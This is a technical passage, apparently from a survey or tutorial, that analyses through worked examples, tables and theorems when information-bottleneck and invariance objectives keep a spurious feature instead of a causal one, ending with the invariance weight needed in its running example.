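The match can also be approximate. Suppose every event with a test probability of at least ε is at least ρ times as likely in training as at test. The guarantee then holds with roughly 1/ρ times as many examples. In the two-bit example, if S differs from C in 10% of training cases and 90% of test cases, ρ is 1/9. About nine times as many examples are then enough, and the training cases in which S and C differ rule out S as a predictor. If S and C differ in only 0.1% of training cases, ρ is 1/900. If they never differ in training, ρ is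 zero and no amount of data is enough.

With noisy labels, Aaronson and colleagues bound the test error by

(lowest training error + lowest sum of training and test error for a single rule) / ρ + ε.

This bound can be too weak to help. In the running example with three noisy coins, let S be wrong 10% of the time in training and 90% at test. The lowest training error is 0.1, which S achieves. The lowest sum of training and test error is 0.5, which C achieves with 0.25 in each environment. C and S differ in 30% of training cases and 70% of test cases, so ρ is 0.43. The bound is then 1.4, which is higher than any possible error rate, so it does not rule out the 90% test error of a rule that uses S.

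The theorem justifies leaving out features that a rule does not need, but not choosing C over S when either one is enough, since a rule that uses only S is just as sparse as a rule that uses only C.

### A copy that is almost perfect

Compression has the same limitation when S is a very accurate copy of C. In the two-bit example, C and S each take 1 bit, no matter how often they differ. The other quantities change as follows.

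| Share of training cases where S differs from C | Error of S | Entropy of both together | Advantage of C over S at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1.469 | 4.69 |
| 1% | 1% | 1.081 | 0.81 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.011 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0 |

The last column applies to the weighted objective, H(Z) − β I(Z;Y). C keeps an advantage as long as S makes any errors, but the advantage shrinks as those errors become rarer. In the version with a risk threshold, however, S meets a threshold of r = 0.01 from the second row onwards and ties with C at 1 bit, so the objective does not favor C.

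Setting r to zero helps only if the training set contains exceptions. With a difference rate of 0.1%, a set of 1,000 examples has a 37% chance of containing none. S is then a perfect copy in the training data. The theorem of Ahuja and colleagues does not cover that case, because it requires noise that takes at least two values.

A small asymmetry can break the tie against the causal feature. Suppose half the pictures show cows and half show camels, and let S record whether there is grass. All the camel pictures lack grass, and so do a tenth of the cow pictures, so predicting the animal from S gives a 5% error. Since 45% of the pictures contain grass, S has an entropy of h(0.45) = 0.993 bits, slightly less than the 1 bit for the kind of animal. With any error threshold from 0.05 up to one half, grass is therefore accurate enough and has strictly lower entropy than a feature that identifies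 the animal perfectly.

### Two causal bits against one better bit

In these cases S predicts no better than C. In the exclusive-or example of Ahuja and colleagues, S is both more accurate and smaller. The next table uses label noise q = 0.25 for the two causal bits, C₁ and C₂, and error rate c = 0.1 for S. Its values are for an encoder that keeps or drops whole features.

| Representation | Entropy in bits | Error | Information about the label in bits |
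|---|---|---|---|
| One causal bit | 1 | 50% | 0 |
| Both causal bits | 2 | 25% | 0.189 |
| S alone | 1 | 10% | 0.531 |
| All three | 2.881 | 10% | 0.601 |

The objective doesn't select the causal bits at any threshold r. If r is between 0.1 and 0.25, S qualifies but the causal bits don't. If r is between 0.25 and 0.5, both qualify, but S takes half as many bits. If r is 0.5 or higher, a constant representation qualifies and takes no bits.

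In the weighted objective, adding both causal bits to S increases the compression term by 1.881 bits and the prediction term by 0.070 bits, so it improves the objective only when β exceeds 26.9. The retention threshold was 12.6 in the running example, where C was a single bit with the same error. Adding only one causal bit doesn't improve the objective at any β, because one bit of an exclusive-or is uninformative without the other. A procedure that adds features one at a time would therefore never select the pair.

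Changing c separates the effects of size and accuracy. At c = 0.25, S and the causal pair are equally accurate, and the bottleneck still selects S because it is smaller. At c = 0.3, S is less accurate than the pair. If the threshold r is between 0.25 and 0.3, only representations with both causal bits qualify, and the bottleneck selects the pair alone because it is the smallest of these. If r is between 0.3 and 0.5, the bottleneck selects S.

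### Two counterexamples in which S looks invariant

Ahuja and colleagues relied on the invariance constraint to exclude S in the exclusive-or example. Deng and Jia constructed two problems in which S also satisfies that constraint, so IB-IRM fails along with IB-ERM.

In the first, S is a cause of the causal feature C = S + W, where W is noise. The label is 1 if C is at least zero, apart from label noise with rate q. Where the table gives two values, each has probability one half.

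| Environment | S | W | C | Label before noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | −2 | −1 or 1 | −3 or −1 | 0 |
| Training 2 | 2 | −1 or 1 | 1 or 3 | 1 |
| Test | 1 | −2 or 2 | −1 or 3 | 0 or 1 |

S is constant within each training environment, so its entropy there is 0 bits, while C has 1 bit. The objective sums the entropies of the separate environments, so S adds nothing to it. The rule "predict 1 if S is positive" has an error of q in both training environments, which is the lowest possible, so it also meets the invariance constraint. In the test environment S is always 1, so the rule always predicts 1 and has an error of 0.5.

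New values of C don't explain this failure, because −1 and 3 both occurred in training. A rule based on the sign of C would still have had an error of q. Computing entropy over the pooled data would not help either, because S would then have 1 bit and C would have 2.

The example is artificial in that each training environment contains only one label before noise, so anything that identifies the environment also predicts the label. A medical dataset would have this structure if one hospital supplied all the scans of patients with a disease and another supplied all the scans of patients without it.

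In the second counterexample, both labels occur in every environment. C is equally likely to be −4, −3, −2, 2, 3 or 4, and the label is 1 if C is positive. This time the label causes S.

| Environment | S when the label is 0 | S when the label is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Training 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Test | 1 | −1 |

C has an entropy of log₂ 6 = 2.585 bits, and S has 1 bit in each environment. If there is no label noise, the sign of either feature predicts the training labels perfectly, so the bottleneck selects S because it has lower entropy. The invariance constraint doesn't rule out S, because its values differ only in size between the training environments and the same sign rule is optimal in both. At test time the sign of S reverses, and every prediction is wrong.

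### A general condition for failure

Deng and Jia generalised these cases in a theorem. Suppose C meets the conditions of Ahuja and colleagues: its training values are bounded, they keep clear of the boundary, and they include every value that occurs elsewhere. Suppose also that

1. a linear boundary separates the values of S that occur with label 1 from those that occur with label 0, across all training environments together, and
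2. H(C) > H(S) in every training environment.

Under these conditions, IB-IRM fails at every risk threshold, and IB-ERM, IRM and ordinary training fail too. By the first condition, some classifier that uses only S makes no training errors, so it has the lowest possible risk and satisfies the invariance constraint. By the second condition, it also has lower entropy than a classifier that uses C. Since S can change arbitrarily in new environments, this classifier has no performance guarantee there. Only the bottleneck methods need the second condition to fail, because ordinary training and IRM can fail whenever a classifier on S is among their optimal solutions.

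These conditions are sufficient for failure but not necessary. In the exclusive-or example, S mispredicts some training examples, so it does not separate the labels, but IB-ERM still selects it. With label noise, the first counterexample also falls outside the theorem, because the same value of S then occurs with both labels.

Deng and Jia argue that perfect separation is common in high dimensions. They randomly labeled d random points in d dimensions, with d between 100 and 10,000, and a linear classifier reached zero training error in all 100 runs. If S takes one random value per label in each environment, n environments contribute 2n points, so separation is likely whenever n is less than half the dimension of S.

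That argument depends on S barely varying within an environment, which may be true of a fixed camera's background or a scanner's watermark. But pastures differ between photographs, so the number to compare with the dimension is closer to the number of photographs than the number of environments. More varied backgrounds also have higher entropy, which makes the second condition harder to meet.

### Three ways to compare the features

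The theorem compares H(S) with H(C), which measures only the size of the features. *Tackling Distribution Shifts in Task-Oriented Communication with Information Bottleneck* uses the same comparison to argue that colour may displace digit shape because colour has lower entropy. A second comparison, between H(Y|S) and H(Y|C), measures how well each feature predicts the label, since the better predictor leaves less uncertainty about it.

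Work on graphs uses a third comparison, between H(S|Y) and H(C|Y). Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, study the classification of graphs such as molecules. One part of each graph, C, has a stable relation to the label, and another part, S, merely tends to occur with it. In their example, the label depends on whether the graph contains a house-shaped or ring-shaped part, and houses usually occur next to a grid.

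They use the third comparison to say which methods should work. The earlier method CIGA looks for the part that graphs with the same label have most in common, and it suits problems where H(S|Y) is larger than H(C|Y). DisC, another method, extracts the part that a network learns most easily, treats it as spurious and learns from what is left. It is meant for problems where H(S|Y) is smaller than H(C|Y). Their own method, GALA, is meant for both.

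Chen and colleagues describe this as a comparison of how strongly each part correlates with the label. That is correct for the simple graphs in their theory if each part is one of two equally likely shapes. In general, however,

H(S|Y) − H(C|Y) = [H(S) − H(C)] + [H(Y|S) − H(Y|C)].

The third comparison is the sum of the first two, so a large difference in size can outweigh a difference in predictive strength. The next table shows this for four problems with equally common labels. A 3-bit feature consists of one bit that predicts the label and two random bits unrelated to it. In the first three rows, C and S are independent given the label. Each cell gives the value for C, then for S, and the last column gives the best choice for an encoder that keeps or drops whole features.

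| Problem | H(C), H(S) | H(Y\|C), H(Y\|S) | H(C\|Y), H(S\|Y) | Selected at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C: 3 bits, 5% error; S: 1 bit, 25% error | 3, 1 | 0.286, 0.811 | 2.286, 0.811 | C |
| C: 1 bit, 25% error; S: 3 bits, 5% error | 1, 3 | 0.811, 0.286 | 0.811, 2.286 | S |
| Running example, S with 10% error | 1, 1 | 0.811, 0.469 | 0.811, 0.469 | S |
| Second counterexample of Deng and Jia | 2.585, 1 | 0, 0 | 1.585, 0 | S |

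In the first row, S is wrong five times as often as C, even though H(S|Y) is much smaller than H(C|Y), which would suggest that S has the stronger link to the label. The two random bits in C raise H(C|Y) without affecting how well C predicts. The second row reverses the roles, so comparing the conditional entropies is misleading in the other direction. At β = 10, the objective keeps the better predictor in the first three rows, and size decides only in the fourth, where both features predict perfectly.

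All three comparisons are special cases of one inequality. S alone has a lower objective value than C alone when

H(S) − H(C) < β × [H(Y|C) − H(Y|S)].

As β approaches zero, the right-hand side vanishes and only the features' entropies matter. When β is very large, only predictive strength matters, unless the features are equally good predictors. At β = 1, the objective H(Z) − I(Z;Y) equals H(Z|Y), so the inequality becomes the comparison from the work on graphs. But an empty representation already has H(Z|Y) = 0, the lowest possible value, so keeping either feature cannot improve the objective. The comparison is therefore a poor guide to what a bottleneck keeps, though it may still suit CIGA, which matches graphs that share a label and has to cope with irrelevant variation between them.

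### What a more capable encoder changes

So far, the entropy required to keep C has been that of the whole feature or of a linear function of it. An encoder that can compute other functions may be able to keep only the useful part of C. In the exclusive-or example, it could output the exclusive-or itself, which takes 1 bit instead of 2. In the counterexamples of Deng and Jia, it could output the sign of C. The next table gives the lowest entropy at which each type of encoder can preserve all of C's information about the label, with entropies per environment for the two counterexamples.

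| Problem | C, linear encoder | C, unrestricted encoder | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| First counterexample | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second counterexample | 2.585 | 1 | 1 |

The 1.5 bits in the first row are the entropy of the sum C₁ + C₂, which is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities of one quarter, one half and one quarter. The sum is 1 exactly when the two bits differ. A linear classifier can't use it, because it would have to label the middle value differently from the two outer ones, but a more flexible classifier can. Aaronson and colleagues address a related problem with sparsity, which is that a rule that uses one feature may use many after the coordinates are rotated. They therefore also prove their theorem for rules that depend on a few linear combinations of the features. By that count, the exclusive-or of two bits needs only one combination.

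With an unrestricted encoder, the difference in entropy disappears in all three rows, as it does whenever C determines the label exactly. A representation with zero error must determine the label, so its entropy is at least H(Y). An encoder that computes the label from C reaches this minimum, so no zero-error representation of S can have lower entropy. The condition H(C) > H(S) therefore describes both the data and the encoder, and Deng and Jia acknowledge that their theory covers only linear encoders and classifiers.

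The same point weakens the argument about coloured digits. The shape of a digit has far more entropy than its colour, but if the penalty applies to a late layer of a deep network, earlier layers can reduce the shape to the single bit that matters, which takes no more bits than the colour. Training may not find this solution, however, because the network may learn to use colour long before it learns to classify shapes.

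In practice, training also replaces entropy with variance, which can rank the features differently. Take the second counterexample and scale each feature so that its smallest absolute value in training is 1. C then takes the values ±1, ±1.5 and ±2, with a variance of 2.42. S is ±2 in one training environment and ±1 in the other, with a variance of 2.5 over the pooled data. A variance penalty therefore slightly favors C, although C has more than twice the entropy of S in each environment. In the first counterexample, the same scaling gives a variance of 5 for C and 1 for S, so the penalty still favors S.

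A more capable encoder cannot make C a better predictor, because processing a feature never adds information about the label. Once the encoder outputs the exclusive-or as a single bit, that example becomes the same as the running example, in which both features are 1 bit, C is wrong 25% of the time, and S is wrong 10% of the time. The objective still keeps S, but now only because S predicts the label better. In the two counterexamples, S and C predict the training labels equally well, so they tie.

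A tie is a problem for other methods too. Chen and colleagues consider a causal part that is wrong 20% of the time and a spurious part that is wrong 10% of the time in one environment and 30% in another. Environment labels make the two easy to tell apart, because only the spurious part's error rate changes. In the pooled data, however, both parts are wrong 20% of the time, and swapping their roles would produce exactly the same data. Any algorithm that sees only the pooled data must therefore fail on either the original problem or the swapped one.

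Chen and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the two parts differ in H(·|Y). But the roles can also be swapped when the error rates differ. If one part is wrong 20% of the time and the other 10%, the pooled data are equally consistent with either part being causal. Knowing that the strengths differ helps only if one also knows whether the causal or the spurious feature is stronger.

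## How the compression setting turns features on and off

An encoder that must keep or drop whole features loses C at a single value of β. The original objective, I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y), also allows noisy encoders, which can pass on a copy of a feature with some of its values flipped at random. This copy takes fewer bits than the feature itself but gives less information about the label. With a noisy encoder, C fades out gradually as β falls and compression increases, and it disappears at a lower β than it does when the encoder must keep or drop whole features.

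### The self-consistent equation

Tishby and colleagues derived a condition that every optimal encoder has to meet. In the form that Goldfeld and Polyanskiy give, but with logarithms to base 2, it is

p(z|x) = p(z) / N(x) × 2^(−β D(x,z)),

D(x,z) = Σ p(y|x) log₂ [p(y|x) / p(y|z)], summed over the labels y.

The left-hand side is the probability that the encoder turns input x into the value z, and N(x) makes these probabilities add up to 1. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures, in bits, how much worse the prediction from z is than the prediction from x. It is zero when the two predictions are the same. The equation is called self-consistent because p(z) and p(y|z) on the right depend on the encoder on the left. For small discrete problems, one can start from any encoder and recalculate p(z), p(y|z) and the encoder in turn until they stop changing, although the result may be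 only locally optimal.

The right-hand side depends on x only through the prediction p(y|x). Two inputs with the same prediction therefore get the same encoding, even if the prediction is based on C for one and S for the other. Inputs with similar predictions get similar encodings, unless β is large enough to magnify the difference.

The running example has four possible inputs. The next table gives the probability that the label is 1 for each of them.

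| Input | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S = 1, C = 1 | 0.9 | 0.964 | 0.997 |
| S = 1, C = 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.971 |
| S = 0, C = 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.029 |
| S = 0, C = 0 | 0.1 | 0.036 | 0.003 |

At ε = 0.25, the two inputs where the features disagree lead to the same prediction, so the optimal encoder doesn't separate them at any β. At ε = 0.1, all four predictions differ. At ε = 0.01, the first two rows are almost equal, and so are the last two, so the encoder gains little by recording anything except S.

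Suppose the encoder could assign the input S = 1, C = 1 either a value z that gives exactly the right prediction or the value that suits S = 1, C = 0. At ε = 0.1, the second value has a divergence of 0.249 bits, so at β = 10 its exponential factor is 2^(−2.49) = 0.18, compared with 1 for the first. At ε = 0.01, the divergence falls to 0.028 bits and the factor rises to 0.83, so the two values are nearly interchangeable. By contrast, assigning the input the value that suits S = 0, C = 1 has a divergence of 1.72 bits at ε = 0.1 and a factor below 0.00001.

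Merging inputs that share a value of S is the same as dropping C. The average divergence this causes equals I(Y;C|S), the gain used in the retention threshold. At ε = 0.1, this gain is 0.070 bits.

### When an encoder starts to keep anything

If compression is strong enough, the best representation is a constant. Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck*, call a problem learnable at a given β if some representation has a lower objective value than a constant. No problem is learnable at β = 1 or below, because Z can't hold more information about the label than it holds about the input. Above that, each problem has its own threshold:

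1 / threshold = the highest possible ratio of I(Z;Y) to I(X;Z).

Wu and colleagues proved that this ratio is at least ρ², where ρ is the maximum correlation, the highest correlation between any function of the input and any function of the label. Learning therefore starts no later than β = 1/ρ². For two binary variables, ρ is just their ordinary correlation. If a fair coin and a noisy copy of it differ with probability f, their correlation is 1 − 2f and the bound is exact. C alone, with f = 0.25, has a squared correlation of 0.25 and a threshold of 4. S alone, with f = 0.1, has a squared correlation of 0.64 and a threshold of about 1.6.

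For handwritten zeros and ones with 20% of the labels flipped, the formula gives a threshold of β = 1/0.6² ≈ 2.8. Networks trained on this data with a variational bottleneck, which approximates the objective, did no better than guessing below β = 3.25, and their accuracy rose sharply above it. Part of the gap between the two thresholds probably comes from the approximation and from limited network capacity, since networks with fewer hidden units started to learn only at higher β. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, also with 20% label noise, the predicted and observed thresholds were both 1.048. With very noisy labels, the threshold could reach about 500.

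Anyone who chooses β by trial already runs this risk. At a β between 1.6 and 4, an encoder would learn a useful predictor from S alone but nothing from C alone. Choosing β by accuracy on data from the training environments would not reveal any problem with the predictor that uses S.

### A faint copy of C

More thresholds follow the first. Wu and Fischer (2020), in *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning*, studied what happens as β continues to rise. They found that accuracy and I(Z;Y) do not grow evenly. At certain values of β, called phase transitions, the current representation stops being a minimum of the objective, and a small change to it gives a better one. A transition occurs when

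β = 1 / (maximum correlation of X and Y given Z)²,

where one takes the correlation among the inputs that share a value of Z, and uses the value of Z for which it is highest. What matters for each new feature is thus the correlation that the representation has not already accounted for.

To apply this to the running example, set Z = S and look only at cases with S = 1. The label is then 1 with probability 1 − ε, so its variance is v = ε(1 − ε). C equals 1 with probability 0.75 when the label is 1 and 0.25 when it is 0, which gives

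covariance of C and Y = v/2,
variance of C = 3/16 + v/4,
squared correlation = (v/2)² / [v × (3/16 + v/4)] = v / (0.75 + v).

Cases with S = 0 give the same result by symmetry. A faint copy of C, one flipped almost half the time, therefore starts to lower the objective at

β = 1 + 0.75 / [ε(1 − ε)].

| ε | Squared correlation of C and Y given S | β at which a faint copy of C pays | β at which all of C pays |
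|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.107 | 9.3 | 12.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.013 | 77 | 105 |

For small ε, the new threshold is roughly 0.75/ε. Allowing noise therefore lowers the β that C requires by about a quarter, but it does not remove the problem, because when ε shrinks, the threshold still rises about as steeply as the old one.

The faint copy improves the objective earlier because the first bits stored about C are the most useful. The next table shows this for ε = 0.1, with S already in the representation.

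| Share of values flipped in the copy of C | Cost in bits | Gain in bits | Cost divided by gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.024 | 0.0026 | 9.4 |
| 25% | 0.160 | 0.0165 | 9.7 |
| 10% | 0.456 | 0.0435 | 10.5 |
| 0% | 0.881 | 0.0700 | 12.6 |

Going from a copy of C with 10% of its values flipped to a perfect copy almost doubles the added compression penalty but increases the predictive gain by only 60%. At β = 10, where the all-or-nothing encoder drops C, the best noisy copy has about a quarter of its values flipped. It improves the objective by only 0.005 from −4.31, the value for S alone, so in practice a trained network might well not learn it.

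Noise helps only if the objective penalizes I(X;Z). IB-ERM and IB-IRM penalize the entropy of Z, which includes the noise. The copy with 40% of its values flipped has an entropy of 0.995 bits, more than the 0.881 bits for a perfect copy, even though it gives less information about the label. The all-or-nothing thresholds therefore apply to both methods.

### Letting the encoder blur S as well

These thresholds assume that the representation already holds S exactly. The full objective also allows a noisy version of S, which changes the optimal representation at strong compression. For ε = 0.1, solving the self-consistent equation gives a constant representation up to β = 1.47. From there to about β = 9.3, the optimal representation is a single noisy bit that mostly follows S.

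C still has some influence on this bit. At β = 2, the bit matches S 96.4% of the time when C agrees with S and 85.5% of the time when it doesn't, because the input then supports a less confident prediction. At β = 5, the figures are 99.996% and 99.6%. Raising β from 2 to 5 weakens the compression but removes most of C's influence, because the bit becomes a closer copy of S. The representation begins to distinguish inputs with the same S but different C only when β is above 9.3.

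In this example, the penalty has to fall to around a fifth of its value at β = 2 before C starts to return to the representation. A small reduction in the penalty leaves even less of C, so someone who tries only that might wrongly conclude that compression wasn't the cause.

Wu and Fischer conjectured that a classification problem has at most one transition fewer than it has classes. The running example is an exception, with two classes and transitions near 1.5 and 9.3. Their own experiments fit the conjecture. They found three transitions for four classes of handwritten digits, each with a different amount of label noise. Networks learned the classes in order of increasing noise, and the noisiest class required a much larger β than the others. Networks learned this class somewhat earlier than the theory predicted, possibly because they were trained on an approximate objective. On noisy CIFAR-10,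 the method predicted nine transitions for ten classes and matched most of the visible early ones, but appeared to miss later ones.

### Gaussian features and a single target

When all the variables are Gaussian, the optimal encoder has an exact formula, which Chechik and colleagues published in 2005. *Intuitive dissection of the Gaussian information bottleneck method* (Galstyan, Tjalma and ten Wolde, 2025) explains it geometrically. The encoder takes weighted sums of the input features and adds Gaussian noise to each. If it uses only one sum, the data determine the weights, and the compression setting determines only the amount of noise.

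In the regression example of Arjovsky and colleagues, the label is Y = C + noise and the spurious feature is S = Y + noise. If the two noise terms have variances a and b, the best prediction of Y is

(b × C + a × S) / (a + b).

The weights on C and S are in the ratio b to a, so the weight on C shrinks smoothly as S becomes less noisy and reaches zero only when S equals Y.

Since the target is a single number, the optimal encoder passes on this prediction plus noise. Park, Fahs and Assaad (2026), in *On the Information Bottleneck for Stable Variables*, give formulas for a one-dimensional input that also apply to this prediction. Let ρ be its correlation with the label. The representation is uninformative up to β = 1/ρ², and above that the ratio of signal variance to noise variance is

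(βρ² − 1) / (1 − ρ²).

If C has variance 1, the critical β is 1.33 when a = b = 1 and 1.05 when a = 1 and b = 0.1. As β rises past the critical value, the signal grows smoothly from zero, and C and S enter the representation together.

β appears nowhere in the ratio of the weights, which are those of ordinary least squares. Compression therefore doesn't reduce C's share any further in this case, and weaker compression doesn't increase it. But the representation is a single sum, and a later classifier that receives only this sum cannot give C and S new weights. If S reverses its relation to the label in another environment, C is no easier to recover at β = 1,000 than at β = 2.

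At weak compression, the running example behaves differently from the Gaussian case. At ε = 0.1, its four inputs each give a different prediction, so a precise enough prediction reveals both C and S. In the Gaussian case, infinitely many combinations of C and S give the same prediction, and the optimal representation never distinguishes them.

The formulas also depend on the shape of the noise. Park and colleagues extended them to heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are much more common. An encoder that adds noise from the same family to a weighted signal still has a critical β, but they proved that above that value, such an encoder is optimal only if the variables are Gaussian.

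### Several targets and dropped directions

If the target has several dimensions, a Gaussian encoder can drop a whole direction (a weighted sum of the features). Each direction then has its own correlation ρ with the target and its own critical β of 1/ρ².

For example, suppose the target has two independent parts. The spurious feature S predicts the first with ρ² = 0.9, and the causal feature C predicts the second with ρ² = 0.25. The critical values are 1.1 and 4. Between them, the optimal representation contains a noisy copy of S and no information about C. C is absent because it is a weaker predictor, even though it is not redundant: S contains no information about the part of the target that C predicts.

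According to Galstyan and colleagues, the encoder starts using a second direction when the information about the target still available from the first has fallen to the most that the second can supply. In the example, S can supply at most 1.66 bits and C at most 0.21, so the encoder starts using C once S has supplied 1.45 bits, which requires 2.38 bits of capacity. The encoder then divides any extra capacity equally between the two. It would never use a second direction that carried no information about the target.

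*Optimal Multitask Representations Under a Rate Constraint* (2026) expresses the same solution as a division of bits. A direction with signal-to-noise ratio h receives ½ log₂ h − τ bits, or none if this is negative, and τ falls as the total budget grows. The difference in bits between any two directions in use is therefore constant. A larger budget brings more directions into use but never reverses their order, so a causal direction with a lower signal-to-noise ratio than a spurious one receives fewer bits whenever either is in use.

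Similar steps appear outside the Gaussian case. *Informational blueprints reveal condition-dependent gene regulatory architectures* (2026) applies a bottleneck to gene regulation and loosens the bottleneck by adding filters, each contributing one component to the compressed variable. The information rises in steps separated by plateaus, and a single one-bit filter captures only part of the most relevant feature. For a simple gene circuit, the information levels off at two filters, the number of proteins that regulate the gene.

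### Labels that the input determines exactly

So far C could always return at a large enough β. This changes if the input determines the label exactly. For that case, Kolchinsky and colleagues proved that a plain copy of the label is an optimal representation at every β above 1. The proof takes one line:

I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y) ≥ (1 − β) I(Z;Y) ≥ (1 − β) H(Y).

The first step holds because Z cannot contain more information about the label than about the input. The second holds because 1 − β is negative and I(Z;Y) is at most H(Y). A copy of the label has I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y) = H(Y), so it reaches the lower bound. When β < 1, the optimal Z is a constant.

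If S equals Y throughout training, a copy of S is a copy of the label, so it is optimal at every β for which the optimal encoder keeps any information. Reaching the bound also requires I(X;Z) to equal I(Z;Y), so Z can't contain any information about the input beyond the label. The earlier conclusion for ε = 0 therefore holds for noisy encoders too, and no finite β can restore C. Without the penalty, adding C to the representation would not change the objective's value. The result also holds when the objective penalizes entropy instead of mutual information.

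If C also determines the label exactly, the two features tie, as before. The result is most harmful when C is noisy, because then the label can be copied only from S.

A little label noise makes little difference. Kolchinsky and colleagues showed that if the labels are within a small distance δ of being deterministic, the optimal representations for all β lie close to the same point, with I(X;Z) and I(Z;Y) both near H(Y). Their distance from that point shrinks in proportion to −δ log δ. This result fits the running example at ε = 0.01, where C adds nothing to S until β reaches 77.

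They also trained networks on handwritten digits with a two-unit bottleneck layer. Varying β produced only three kinds of solution. With no penalty, the layer kept much more information than the label. With a moderate penalty, it formed ten tight clusters, one per digit, and with a strong penalty all the inputs collapsed to one point. The collapse came at a β of about 2.2 instead of 1, which they attributed to practical details of the optimisation.

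The proposed remedy is to square the compression term, which gives better control over how much the representation keeps by making intermediate amounts of compression reachable. On the digits, this produced solutions with six or three clusters. It would not help to recover C when S equals Y, because every optimal representation with fewer than H(Y) bits then contains only information about the label. A different setting would yield a less complete copy of S.

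Kolchinsky and colleagues argue that most classification datasets are deterministic in practice, if only because each input occurs once and has one recorded label. By that standard, even the coloured digits with their 25% label noise are deterministic, since a network could memorise the label of every image. An unrestricted encoder would then copy the memorised labels and need neither colour nor shape. The thresholds for the running example apply to an encoder that cannot memorise individual images and must rely on features that many images share.

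### Measuring which feature loses bits first

With one bottleneck for the whole input, it is hard to see where the information in Z came from. A noisy bit that mostly follows S may still contain a trace of C, and in the Gaussian case the two features are mixed into one sum. Murphy and Bassett (2022), in *The Distributed Information Bottleneck reveals the explanatory structure of complex systems*, avoid this by giving each feature X_i its own encoder and its own noisy representation U_i. A network then combines the representations to predict the label. In the convention used here, the objective is

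minimise the sum of I(U_i;X_i) over all features − β I(U;Y),

where U stands for all the representations together. One starts with weak compression, increases it gradually and records how many bits remain for each feature.

The method was tested on a logic circuit with ten binary inputs and one output. As compression increased, two inputs dropped out first, and the last to remain was the one that passed through the fewest gates on its way to the output. A calculation of how much each possible subset of inputs reveals about the output then showed that, at every stage, the remaining inputs were the most informative subset of their size.

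In the running example, this objective penalizes C more than a shared bottleneck does, because it measures each feature separately and doesn't reduce the penalty for C's overlap with S. With S already encoded, adding a faint copy of C improves the objective only once β exceeds 1 / [ε(1 − ε)]. At ε = 0.1 this threshold is 11.1, compared with 9.3 for a shared bottleneck. The threshold for encoding S alone is 1.6. As compression strengthens, the bits for C would therefore fall to zero near β = 11, while S would stay almost intact. Because the encoders are separate, no trace of C would remain below that point.

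*Interpretability with Full Complexity by Constraining Feature Information* (2022) applies the method to tables of data. A single training run covers the whole range of compression because β changes on a logarithmic scale during training. For a dataset with one column per feature, such as hospital records, such a run could show whether a given value of β removes a column that doctors consider causal.

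The order in which features lose bits reflects how useful they are in the training data, so it can't show which is spurious. The order also depends on how one divides the input. In another test, the inputs were positions in the *Mona Lisa* and the output was the colour at each position. Splitting position into horizontal and vertical coordinates showed that the vertical one mattered more, whereas splitting it into distances from four points gave a different set of approximations. For photographs, someone would have to separate the animal from the ground before the method could measure how many bits each keeps.

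## What an invariance penalty can and cannot rescue

The bottleneck objective does not use environment labels, which can show that the relation between S and the label changes across environments. An invariance penalty uses the environment labels to increase the loss when that relation changes.

### What the environment adds once Z is known

Let E be the environment an example comes from. The penalty is

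I(Y;E|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|Z,E),

the number of bits that E adds about the label when Z is already known. It is zero if Z supports the same prediction in every environment.

In the running example, suppose the two training environments are equally common. If C = 1, the label is 1 with probability 0.75 in both, so E adds no information about the label and the penalty on C is zero. If S = 1, the probability is 0.8 in one environment and 0.9 in the other. When the environment is unknown, the probability is the average, 0.85, which leaves h(0.15) = 0.610 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the environment reduces this to the average of h(0.2) and h(0.1), which is 0.595 bits. The penalty on S is the difference, 0.0144 bits.

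The penalty on C and S together is 0.0123 bits. C already explains part of the label, so E has slightly less to add, but adding C does not remove the penalty.

This condition is stricter than IRM's. *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization* proves that if the penalty is zero, the expected label given Z is the same in every environment, but the converse does not hold. For example, if the label given C has the same mean in every environment but a larger variance in one, IRM accepts C even though I(Y;E|C) is positive.

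### From mutual information to a training loss

The same paper adds the penalty to the bottleneck and calls the result the invariant information bottleneck:

maximise I(Z;Y) − λ I(Y;E|Z) − b I(X;Z).

Here λ is the weight of invariance relative to prediction, and b is 1/β. To estimate the penalty, the method trains two classifiers, one that receives only the representation Z and one that receives both Z and E. The first classifier's loss estimates H(Y|Z) and the second's estimates H(Y|Z,E), so the difference between them estimates I(Y;E|Z). Training then adjusts the encoder to shrink this difference.

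Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, fit a separate classifier w_e in each environment and compare it with the shared classifier w:

minimise R(w∘Φ) + λ × Σ [R_e(w∘Φ) − R_e(w_e∘Φ)].

R is the loss on all the training data, and each R_e is weighted by its environment's share of the data. With cross-entropy loss and the best possible classifiers, the sum equals I(Y;E|Z), so the two methods use the same penalty. ZIN has no compression term. Its main purpose is to infer environments from side information, but the formula works equally well with known ones.

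IB-IRM uses the gradient penalty from the original IRM paper, known as IRMv1. With w as the scale of the model's output, it is

λ × Σ [slope of R_e(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1]².

This version needs no separate classifiers. *Tackling Distribution Shifts in Task-Oriented Communication with Information Bottleneck* derives a similar gradient penalty as an approximation to I(Y;E|Z). If the best classifier for an environment is close to the shared one, it improves on the shared one by about as much as a small gradient descent step would. If the step is proportional to the gradient, that improvement is proportional to the gradient's squared norm.

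### The weight needed in the running example

Without compression, the objective is to minimise H(Y|Z) + λ I(Y;E|Z). C leaves 0.811 bits of uncertainty about the label and S leaves 0.610, so S is 0.201 bits better on the first term. I(Y;E|Z) is 0.0144 bits higher for S than for C, so C beats S alone only if λ exceeds 0.201/0.0144, or about 14.

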